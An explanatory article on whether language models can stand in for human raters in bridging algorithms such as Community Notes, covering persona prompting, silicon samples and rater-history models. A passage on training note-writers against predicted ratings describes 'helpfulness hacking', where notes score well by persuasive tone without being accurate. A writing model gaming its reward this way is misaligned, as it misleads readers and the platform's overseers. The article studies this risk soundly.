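# Language models as simulated partisan raters in place of human bridging judgments

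## How bridging scores work and what a simulated rater has to predict

Bridging means ranking or selecting texts by the approval they get from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. The best-known working example is Community Notes, where users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) write short notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm uses those ratings to compute a bridging score for each note, and X shows the note to all its users if the score is high enough.

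Volunteers rate the notes, but many notes never get enough ratings, so researchers and platforms have begun to predict ratings with language models. A simulated rater is any model that predicts the rating a given person, or kind of person, would give. Whether its predictions are good enough depends on how the scoring algorithm uses them.

### Writers, raters and statuses

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. To join, users needed a phone number from a US carrier, two-factor authentication and a year without breaking Twitter's rules, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff described the algorithm. New contributors have to rate notes before they can write them. Twitter announced in 2022 that they would start with a Rating Impact score of zero, gain points by reliably identifying helpful and unhelpful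 notes, and be able to write once they reached five. Since September 2025, AI programs have also proposed notes, but human contributors' ratings still determine which notes X shows (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

Contributors can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, the algorithm codes these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0; the 2022 paper used only 0 and 1. Each note has one of three statuses. If a note is Currently Rated Helpful, all X users see it. If it is Currently Rated Not Helpful, raters across the divide have rejected it. Needs More Ratings covers all other notes, including those with many ratings but no agreement.

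For its first year, the system rated a note Helpful if at least 84% of its raters approved, whichever camp they belonged to. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compare that period with the one after it in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Under the old rule, a note could pass despite opposition from most of the smaller camp if the other camp was large enough. Among 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, for example, a note would reach 84% if everyone on the left approved and 16 of the 20 on the right rejected it. Twitter replaced the rule with the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022.

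### The rating model

The algorithm predicts the rating r that user u gives to note n as a sum of four terms:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The global intercept, μ, is raters' general readiness to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept, i_u, is an individual rater's leniency. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on an axis of disagreement, and the algorithm infers both positions from the ratings alone. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the bridging score, the part of a note's approval that neither its raters' leniency nor their positions explain.

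Suppose μ is 0.3 and a note has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of −0.3. For a rater with a leniency of 0.1 and a factor of −1, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of +1, it predicts 0.3.

The algorithm is given no information about political affiliation. The LessWrong post reports that negative factors roughly correspond to the political left, but Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the sign is arbitrary, since flipping the sign of every factor leaves the product of any person's factor and any note's factor unchanged. Bertani and colleagues add that the factor may capture disagreements other than partisan ones. The model uses one factor per person and per note because adding a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073 in the early data.

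The algorithm finds all these numbers together by minimising the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on size. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. Wojcik and colleagues penalised intercepts more heavily because they thought that showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

With these uneven penalties, one-sided approval ends up in the note factor. Suppose that raters at −1 rate a note 0.4 higher than the model expects, and raters at +1 rate it 0.4 lower. Raising the note intercept by 0.4 would correct the predictions for the first group but worsen them for the second, and would add a penalty of 0.15 × 0.16 = 0.024. Setting the note factor to −0.4 corrects the predictions for both groups with a penalty of 0.0048, a fifth as large. If both groups instead rate the note 0.4 higher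 than expected, no factor can account for that, because any value that raises the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. The algorithm then has to raise the intercept, despite the larger penalty.

A note becomes Currently Rated Helpful when its intercept reaches 0.40 and Currently Rated Not Helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay at Needs More Ratings. The live system adds further rules to these main thresholds. For example, the Helpful threshold rises to 0.50 if enough raters attach the same negative tag to a note.

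Goyal and colleagues also describe the score, the note intercept, as an average of the note's ratings with viewpoint removed. The formula subtracts the global intercept, the rater's leniency and the product of the two factors from each rating, adds up what remains, and divides by the number of ratings plus a constant that comes from the penalty. This constant shrinks the score toward zero when ratings are few. If the constant were 5, for example, a note with 5 ratings would keep half of its average and a note with 45 would keep nine tenths.

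With the positions held fixed, every rating counts equally in that average. Cross-camp approval matters because the subtraction does not remove it, but does remove most of the approval that comes from one side. People, including Bertani and colleagues, often mistakenly describe the algorithm as giving extra weight to approval from raters who have disagreed in the past.

### Eighty on the left, twenty on the right

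In a hypothetical pool of 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of Note A, while 70% of each group approves of Note B.

| | Left (80 raters) | Right (20 raters) | Pooled approval | Midpoint of the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A wins on pooled approval, because 74 raters (72 + 2) like it and 70 like B. This calculation of the bridging score leaves out the penalties, treats all raters as equally lenient, and places the left at −1 and the right at +1. To predict 0.9 for A on the left and 0.1 on the right, the model needs a level of 0.5 and a factor of −0.4. For B, the level is 0.7 and the factor is zero. If the global intercept is, say, 0.30, subtracting it from each level gives B a score of 0.40, which is just enough for Helpful status, and A a score of 0.20, which is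 too low for it to appear on the site.

This result depends a good deal on the example's assumption that zero lies midway between the two camps, because the note intercept comes from the predicted rating of someone at position zero. If zero were the average position of all hundred raters (with the left at −0.4 and the right at +1.6), the same arithmetic would return A's score to 74%, and A would win. In the live system, the penalties and the full set of ratings determine where zero falls, so using the midpoint simplifies how the score works.

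Survey evidence suggests that the real bridging score favours notes that both parties find more helpful. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to Twitter users outside the programme and asked them for their party. Compared with notes from baseline methods, Democrats found the notes that the bridging algorithm chose about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten. Nearly 80% of Democrats still called the chosen notes helpful, against close to half of Republicans, so a high bridging score among contributors does not imply equal approval among the public.

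### Why anyone would simulate the raters

Rating is unpaid, and a note needs about ten ratings before it can become Helpful and about five before it can become Not Helpful. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system, looked at notes from 2 to 29 June 2026 that were still at Needs More Ratings. They found that 54% had fewer than ten ratings, so those notes had no real chance of publication, whatever their merits.

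The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation of seven months of data, reports 304 ratings per successful note for AI writers and 908 for human writers. There is also little time to collect ratings. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes appeared 26 hours after the post on average, while posts get half of their reposts in about six hours. AI writers can produce far more notes than before, and all of these notes depend on the same volunteers for ratings.

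Two kinds of simulated rater could supply the missing ratings. A persona-prompted rater is a general language model prompted to answer as a person with specified politics or background. A rater-history model learns from real people's past ratings to predict their next ones.

A persona comes with a label such as "Republican", but the algorithm has no party labels, only positions inferred from behaviour, so using a persona means assuming that its label corresponds to a place on the axis. A rater-history model avoids that assumption, but its data are limited by what people choose to rate. Contributors mostly rate notes that they come across while using the site, and they can skip notes that they do not find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues also mention research in which contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side. Simulating everybody's opinion of every note therefore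 requires extrapolating from the notes people chose to rate.

It also matters which raters are simulated. In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it discarded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with some whose own notes had done badly. This removed roughly half of all raters and ratings, so an accurate simulation of the whole pool would not match the pool that determined the final scores.

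### What each use needs from the simulation

Platforms and researchers might put simulated raters to three uses, which differ a lot in how much accuracy they demand.

The mildest use is pre-screening, where a model decides which texts reach human raters. X's largest AI writer already uses models that predict Helpful status to filter its drafts before any contributor sees them. Pre-screening only requires the simulation to rank notes correctly by bridging score. If it scores every note 0.2 too high, the operator can raise the cutoff by 0.2 and get the same result. A filter that predicts pooled approval instead would pass Note A to the raters and hold back Note B, which they would have published. Human raters can still reject a bad note that the filter passes, but a good note it holds back gets no ratings, so the mistake doesn't show up in the data.

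A second use is as a training reward. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper by academics and Community Notes staff, proposes training note-writing models this way, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how various types of user would rate a draft. The system would then combine these simulated ratings into an expected note intercept, and training would push the writing model toward drafts with higher expected intercepts.

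A predictor used as a training reward has to *withstand optimisation*, which means staying accurate on the odd texts a model produces when it is trained to score well. Ranking existing notes correctly is not enough, because training favours drafts that score well, including those that do so by mistake. If a thousand candidate notes each have a true intercept of 0.10, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest predicted intercept will be about 0.42 on average. That note would appear to qualify for Helpful status, although it is no better than the other 999. A predictor with errors of that size might still be a serviceable filter.

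Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which notes earn high helpfulness ratings by being persuasive and neutral in tone without being accurate. They also warn that writing models may settle on one bland style that offends no one. If bland notes really do score best, this second problem could occur even with a perfect predictor, so more accurate simulation would not fix it. They suggest rewarding novelty in style and framing as well as the predicted score.

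The third use is to replace people, so that simulated ratings go into the algorithm and determine what the public sees. This requires the full pattern of disagreement, meaning who approves of what, and alongside whom. In the example with 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, suppose that a simulation is perfect for the left but makes the right too moderate, so that 30% of right-leaning raters approve of A instead of 10%, and 50% approve of B instead of 70%. Pooled approval changes by only four points, from 74% to 78% for A and from 70% to 66% for B. But the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates is now 60% for both notes, so B loses its entire lead. Errors about the smaller camp barely show in an overall accuracy figure, but that camp's approval counts for half of the bridging score in this example.

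A simulation can fail even when it gets every note's total approval exactly right. Suppose it reproduces the 74% approval for A, but with 74% of each camp approving. The disagreement over A then looks like random noise instead of a split between camps. The algorithm would find no factor that explains it, give A a level of 0.74, and publish A ahead of B. This simulation would pass any test that compared average ratings note by note, even though it had reduced the bridging algorithm to ranking notes by overall approval.

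Li and colleagues reject this third use, regardless of how accurate the models are. They think people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes rather than who writes them, so language models may write notes but only humans should rate them. X kept to this division through June 2026, when contributors' ratings were still the only way for a note to reach Helpful status.

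## Prompting a language model to answer as a partisan

An operator can prompt a language model with many descriptions of people on each side of politics to estimate how the two camps would receive a text. This method needs no past ratings, so the operator can use it on a text that nobody has rated yet.

### From a persona to a camp's average

The description of the partisan, or persona, can be as short as a political label. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) used one sentence telling the model that it was a left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. Many studies instead use a demographic profile that includes age, gender, race and education as well as party and ideology. The longest personas are life stories of about two thousand words, usually written by a language model.

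The prompt then gives the item and its answer options. Antelmi and colleagues showed the model a tweet or news passage and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was to endorse the text. For Community Notes, the item would be a post and its note, and the options would be the site's three ratings.

The operator must then turn the model's output into a rating, a step known as the readout. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so one method is to read off the probabilities of the answer options. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that these probabilities can disagree with the answer the model would write out in full, because a full answer may start with words such as "My answer is". Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities, so researchers instead sample one answer, or sample several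 and tally them.

Researchers can also ask the model to state the percentage for each answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) chose this method because earlier research had found that option probabilities are concentrated on too few answers and that stated percentages are closer to human data. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tried a variant in which the model answers five paraphrases of the same prompt.

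How widely the model's probabilities should be spread across answers depends on whom the persona represents. If it represents all Republicans, the spread should match that of Republicans' actual answers. If it represents one particular Republican, the spread should be much narrower, because people asked the same question twice mostly give the same answer.

In the last step, the operator converts each persona's probabilities for a note into an expected rating, then averages these ratings separately for the left-leaning and right-leaning personas. Community Notes codes helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, so probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% give an expected rating of 0.75. The party gap is the difference between the two averages, and the within-party spread is how much ratings vary within each group.

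### Silicon samples and algorithmic fidelity

The method goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Out of One, Many*, used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in US surveys, based on that person's own demographic answers. A typical backstory began by saying that the speaker was conservative, a strong Republican, white and male. GPT-3 then completed the same tasks as the human participants.

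Argyle and colleagues called the result a silicon sample. It was meant to solve the problem that the people whose writing a model learns from are not a representative public. In their notation, V is a vote or an answer and B is a backstory:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories

Without correction, a model's estimates reflect its own mix of backstories, P(B). Silicon sampling replaces that mix with the one in a representative survey. Suppose a model predicts 80% approval on the left and 30% on the right. If its own mix is 70% left and 30% right, its overall estimate is 65%. If the survey is evenly split, the corrected estimate is 55%. The correction changes only the mix, so it depends on the model's answers for each backstory, P(V | B), already being accurate.

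Argyle and colleagues called that second requirement algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which patterns among ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model match those in human groups. They set four criteria for it, without numerical thresholds. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, they should be able to infer the persona from the answers, and the answers should follow naturally from the persona in form and content. The answers should also relate to one another, and to demographics and behaviour, as they do in human data, which the paper calls pattern correspondence.

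In Argyle and colleagues' first study, GPT-3 and human partisans each listed four words to describe Democrats and Republicans. The 2,873 people hired to evaluate 7,675 of these lists judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two further studies, on voting and on closed survey questions, found similar relationships between demographics, attitudes and behaviour in human samples and in "silicon samples" of respondents simulated by GPT-3. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could confidently use silicon samples to explore hypotheses about US politics before paying for human subjects, but they did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

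Bridging depends mostly on the fourth criterion, because a bridging algorithm relies on who agrees with whom. Later studies have tested that criterion much more rigorously, and the models have done badly.

### Simulated partisans follow the party line too closely

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report the most detailed test in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, using three US surveys. In the first, 622 respondents answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, most of them twice, ten days apart. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they took 856 people and 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, abortion and civil liberties. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

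Each model received a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and answered in that person's place. Two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, are open, so Bang and colleagues could read the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. They tested OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1-Sol on the first survey only. The table gives each statistic as a multiple of its human value, so 1 is a perfect match. The last column compares two separate samples of people to show how much the figures vary by chance.

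| Ratio to the human value | Qwen (three surveys) | Gemma (three surveys) | GPT-6.1-Sol (one survey) | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Party gap | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Within-party spread | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

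Every model placed the simulated parties too far apart and made their members too alike. Compared with people's answers, the simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance.

The two distortions compound. Suppose two equally large human parties differ by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each. Party then explains 10% of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol multiplied the gap between parties by 2.23 and the standard deviation within them by 0.41, which would raise that share to 77%.

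GPT-6.1-Sol, the frontier model in the test, was the most extreme on every statistic, so the test gives no sign that the problem disappears as models improve. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other. The open models answered each question separately and still showed the same pattern.

Other studies of opinion questions have found similar results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in General Social Survey respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers and up to about 67% in models' answers.

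In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as these respondents and compared the answers with the participants' own. The personas included much more than party, such as personal values and country. The variance explained by the persona equalled 62% of the total variance in human answers for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. For the real participants, the same characteristics explained 19%.

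The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer for people with the same profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. But they correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the individuals they were supposed to represent. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, since the model gives the typical answer for a profile and leaves out most of the differences among people who share it. They also found that the synthetic answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

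People who share a profile still answer differently from one another, and repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12% as much variation. A hundred answers from one Republican persona are therefore a poor substitute for answers from a hundred Republicans.

When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes, the persona still explained about half as much variation as before, and the models relied on a few of the remaining attributes.

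These failures are easy to miss because many researchers check only averages. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported that simulated behaviour varied less than people's.

The size of the party gap also depends on what the persona includes. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) compared how warmly simulated partisans felt toward the two parties with responses to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Full personas exaggerated the gap. Removing only the statements about feelings toward the parties reduced the gap to the survey's value, and removing more made it smaller than the survey's.

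### Why noisier answers look more human

There are three usual ways to make a simulated partisan follow the party line less closely. Researchers raise the temperature, which makes the model's choice among possible answers more random, add an instruction that real people often hold mixed views, or give each persona a backstory. Bang and colleagues tested all three and found that the gains came largely from randomness.

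They measured how consistently each simulated person answers with test-retest reliability, the correlation between two independent answers from the same simulated person. Random answering weakens every correlation. If half of the variance in each answer is noise, the correlation between two answers is half of what it would be without the noise. If the simulated public's opinions correlate at 0.4 and real people's correlate at 0.2, that noise would make the simulation appear to match the human data perfectly.

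In the first survey, Qwen's reliability under these remedies was only 33% to 59% of the human level, even in the settings that scored best overall. With the plain demographic persona, it was 52%. Real people switched sides on a question in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while the simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1%.

Bang and colleagues then made the same personas answer consistently by sharpening their probabilities. Sharpening raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one, so that the most likely answer gets nearly all the probability. This made the match with human correlations much worse. Their error measure compares the full table of correlations between questions with the human table, and it gives a difference of 1.10 between two human samples. The personas with remedies had errors of 1.46 to 1.87 before sharpening and 2.24 to 2.54 afterwards. Without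 the noise, the personas in each party had converged on that party's most common pattern of answers.

The instruction to avoid the party line reduced the party gap, but for every model and survey it also made simulated members of the same party even more alike than the plain persona did. For GPT-6.1-Sol, within-party spread fell from 41% of the human level to 33%.

Low reliability affects only some models. Gemma's plain personas were about as consistent as people, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were at least as consistent, so their main fault is excessive party structure.

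### Longer life stories

A richer backstory might still help if it gave each persona a stable character. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They had language models answer open-ended interview questions from an oral history project, with each reply conditioned on the ones before it. A second model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones or contained irrelevant text such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 life stories averaging roughly 2,500 tokens each.

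Kang and colleagues used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They argue that assistant training replaces many voices with a single cautious and often liberal one. They matched life stories to real survey participants by demographics and asked the simulated people how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded they found each party.

Human Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the same party differed by about 1.6 points. The interview personas reproduced 43% to 82% of that gap, depending on the model, while personas made from a plain list of demographic questions and answers reproduced 3% to 42%. All of these simulations made partisans too mild, the opposite of what Bang and colleagues found. Bang and colleagues used mostly instruction-tuned models and asked about policy rather than the other party, and either might explain the difference.

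A comparison with GPT-4o, a model trained as an assistant, suggests that this training affects how a model simulates partisans. Kang and colleagues gave it the same kind of life story, plus reflections on the person written by simulated experts. The resulting gaps were fairly close to the human ones, at 77% and 93% of their size. But relative to the spread of answers, they were over 50% too large, which implies that simulated partisans varied only about half as much as real ones. The model rarely gave extreme answers such as "a lot more immoral".

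On a harder question, how people think the other party sees them, this GPT-4o method got the direction of people's error wrong for Democrats. People tend to overestimate how extreme the other party's views of them are, but the simulated Democrats underestimated it. The interview personas got the direction right with all five base models.

Interviews with more questions matched human answers more closely, and filtering out contradictions reduced the distance from the human distribution by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. However, that distance compares overall distributions of answers, which look the same whether a group's members truly differ or each answers at random. The backstories that Bang and colleagues tested were unreliable on Qwen, but they were only 120 to 150 words long, so it is unclear whether longer interviews have the same fault.

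### Giving each persona stable views of its own

Bang and colleagues propose a more direct solution, writing each simulated person's departures from the party line into the persona. Their latent-predisposition personas add three randomly drawn elements to the usual demographic profile, none of them based on a real respondent's answers.

Each persona has a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. It also has a set of priorities among six values, including tradition, security and achievement, and a list of positions relative to the person's own party. For example, one persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate, and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

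Highly engaged personas never depart from the party line, while those with low engagement depart from it on about four issues in five. This follows an old finding in political science, usually credited to Philip Converse, that consistent ideology is found mostly among people who follow politics closely.

The method then sharpens the answers. With Bang and colleagues' setting, a 60–40 split between two options becomes about 94–6. Sharpening did harm when personas in a party were nearly identical, but here it preserves differences that the persona text created. Finally, a calibration step shifts the answers to match published human totals, usually by party, while keeping the personas in the same order on each question.

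On Qwen in the first survey, the new personas reached 95% of human reliability with a correlation error of 1.68. A life-story persona had a lower error, 1.46, but reached only 43% of human reliability. When Bang and colleagues compared all methods at 90% of human reliability, the new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey. On Qwen in the first survey, their error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. The margin was unconvincing in one combination, where the new personas had the lowest error in only 76% of repeated half-samples.

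The content of the additions appears to matter. In a control experiment, Bang and colleagues replaced them with hobbies and daily routines in the same format, and the error on Qwen rose to 2.10.

The remedy's errors are still larger than the difference between two human samples. On Gemma, it also made the simulated people too stable, with only 0.4% of answers changing sides on a retest. It did not work consistently on GPT-6.1-Sol. Sharpening could not be used there because it needs option probabilities, and the model applied each stated departure from the party to every question in that area, treating a persona who differed on one tax question as differing on all of them. With calibration by party, the new personas did worse than the plain ones on this model (2.22 against 1.91).

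Two of the method's requirements would be awkward for a bridging system. First, the persona has to name each issue, but notes on X can be about anything. When Bang and colleagues left veterans' care and taxes out of the persona, answers on those subjects were as closely tied to the other answers as they were with plain personas. Second, calibration requires human answers to the same question, and the main results used answers broken down by party. Pollsters publish such figures for standard questions, but a new note has no ratings to calibrate against. Without calibration, the method kept its advantage on Qwen but only tied with the best alternative on Gemma.

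### Opinion questions and ratings of texts

Bang and colleagues, Suchecki and Florès, Kang and colleagues, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* all used opinion questions. A bridging system needs ratings of particular texts. There is less evidence on simulating those ratings, and it is less consistent.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how people and models judged the credibility of political headlines. People trusted neutral headlines most, those from their own side next, and those from the other side least. The models understated the gap between own-side and other-side headlines, which was 0.86 times the human gap with GPT 5.2 and only 0.36 times with another model. This may be because a headline's credibility depends on much besides politics, whereas many opinion questions are directly about matters that divide the parties. A model that exaggerates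 the partisan gap on opinion questions will not necessarily exaggerate it on notes.

The study by Antelmi and colleagues is closer in form to note rating. They ran six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of the texts used a persuasion technique (a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear), and the other half used none.

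On tweets without these techniques, left and right personas gave almost the same average endorsement, 3.36 and 3.43 out of 5. On tweets that used them, the left average fell to 2.41 and the right stayed at 3.43, so the gap grew from 0.08 to about 1.02. On news passages it grew only from 0.24 to 0.52. A simulated party gap can therefore depend heavily on how a text is written, even when the personas stay the same. These numbers don't measure the models' accuracy, because there were no endorsements from real left- and right-leaning people to compare them against.

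A proper test of partisan prompting needs several people's ratings of the same text, along with each rater's background. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses such ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text is, but its rater profiles cover gender, age, race and education, not party. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which covers five text-rating tasks including toxicity and politeness, reports that adding more attributes to a persona can reduce agreement with human raters. Both studies are relevant to persona design, but neither measures how ratings differ by party.

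Simulated raters may also react too strongly to wording. Bang and colleagues tested this using an experiment where people read news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before rating federal spending. The messages moved people's answers on the relevant topic by about 0.10 standard deviations. With plain personas, they moved Qwen's answers by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. The latent-predisposition personas reduced this to 0.39–0.48 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma in the main comparisons, still at least three times the human effect.

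*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found a similar problem with ratings of texts. A language model reworded opinion headlines from the US news channel MSNBC, and the researchers compared the reactions of human participants with those of 332 simulated participants, each matched to one of the humans. Rewording made readers more receptive across party lines, but the models overestimated how much. A system that used such raters to choose between drafts of a note would therefore tend to overestimate the effect of rephrasing.

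## Training a model on raters' past ratings

X publishes the ratings behind Community Notes, so anyone can train a model on millions of past ratings to predict how the same contributors would rate a new note.

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained on raters' past ratings to choose among notes written by AI. On 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever gets enough support to appear. A Supernote merges the proposed notes on a post into a single text. GPT-4o-mini drafts 100 candidates. The system removes any that break rules, such as those on neutral wording and links, then picks the candidate with the highest predicted bridging score.

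### The Supernotes rater model

The model takes 1,026 numbers as input. An OpenAI embedding program turns the post into 512 numbers and the note into another 512. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the model can apply what it has learned about one note to others like it. The last two numbers are the rater's factor and intercept, which the Community Notes algorithm inferred from that person's ratings.

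A ten-layer neural network converts these inputs into probabilities for helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings. De and colleagues used 2.1 million ratings of English-language notes, leaving out those from before 2023. They sorted the ratings by date, trained on the earliest 80%, adjusted the settings on the next 10% and tested on the last 10%. If a note had ratings in more than one period, they removed it from the later ones, so no test note had appeared in training.

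They calculated rater positions from ratings up to the end of the relevant period, which keeps out later information. But if that period is the test period, a rater's position could partly reflect the ratings the model is supposed to predict, which would make the results look slightly too good.

The network reached an AUC of 0.85 on the test ratings. AUC measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a case that belongs to a class than to one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Simpler methods, including logistic regression and a random forest, did significantly worse. The network's probabilities were well calibrated. For example, answers it gave a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time.

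The model that De and colleagues call personalised distinguishes raters only by their position (factor) and leniency (intercept). Two raters who match on both get identical predictions for every note, even if one is a nurse who cares about vaccines and the other only follows football.

### From predicted ratings to a score

To score a candidate note, the system draws a simulated jury at random from all Community Notes raters. It then draws each juror's rating from the probabilities predicted for that juror.

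Always taking each juror's most likely answer, instead of drawing one at random from the predicted probabilities, inflates scores. If every juror has a 60% chance of answering "helpful", 25% "somewhat helpful" and 15% "not helpful", drawn ratings will average about 0.725. Taking the most likely answer makes every rating "helpful", for an average of 1. If the global intercept and average leniency add up to 0.4, the note scores 0.325 with drawn ratings, below the 0.40 threshold for Helpful status, and 0.6 with the most likely ones, above it.

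De and colleagues found a ceiling of about 0.6 when they used the model's most likely answers. Sampling ratings instead reduced the average error in predicted note scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

Taking the most likely answer can also hide disagreement. If left-leaning jurors have a 90% chance of rating a note helpful and right-leaning jurors have a 55% chance, "helpful" is the most likely answer in both groups, so a divisive note appears to have unanimous support.

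The last step projects the drawn ratings onto the space that the Community Notes algorithm has fitted to real ratings, keeping the jurors' factors and intercepts fixed. The system subtracts the global intercept and each juror's intercept, which measures leniency, from the drawn ratings. It then fits a straight line to the remainders against the jurors' factors. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height where the juror factor is zero is the note intercept, or bridging score.

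For example, suppose the remainder averages 0.5 among jurors at −1 and 0.1 among jurors at +1. The fitted line has a slope of −0.2 and a height of 0.3 at zero. That height is the same whatever the balance of the jury, as long as the jury includes both camps. A simple average would be 0.42 if 80% of the jurors were at −1.

This calculation is linear in the ratings, so the system could replace the random draws with each juror's expected rating (0.725 in the earlier example) and get the same score on average, without the noise.

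### How often the jury picks the best note

De and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a random sample of 2,000 notes from the test period. For each post, they checked whether the note with the highest simulated score also had the highest score from real ratings. It did for 70% of posts, 1.94 times the rate for guessing, which implies a chance rate of about 36%.

| Proposed notes on the post | Jury picked the best note | Guessing |
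|---|---|---|
| Two | 76% | 50% |
| Three | 73% | 33% |
| More than three | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | about 36% |

The jury succeeded most often on posts with two notes, but guessing is right half the time on those posts. With three notes, the jury did more than twice as well as guessing.

This is good evidence that the model can rank human-written notes on the same post, but weaker evidence that it can decide which notes deserve publication. An average error of 0.09 is large near the threshold, since a note with a predicted score of 0.45 could easily have a true score of 0.36.

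The test also differs from the model's actual use, which is to pick the best of 100 AI-written candidates. As with training rewards, picking the candidate with the highest predicted rating favours those whose predictions are too high. De and colleagues also tested the winning candidates on people, who mostly preferred them to the best existing notes.

### Where the simulated jury came from

The simulated jury comes from work on detecting toxic comments. A standard classifier learns the majority's label for each comment and ignores the minority's judgment. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead modelled each rater. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 raters. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time.

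One approach combines a language model, which processes the comment, with a recommender system like those that predict which films a customer will enjoy. The combined network learns a set of numbers for each rater and for each group the rater belongs to, such as a gender or political affiliation. The group numbers help when a rater has labelled few comments, and the individual numbers record how that person differs from the group.

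An operator then chooses the jury's makeup, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system picks jurors at random from those groups, predicts each juror's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of their averages, so a few badly modelled jurors have little influence.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. When 18 online community moderators designed their own juries, the classification changed for 14% of comments.

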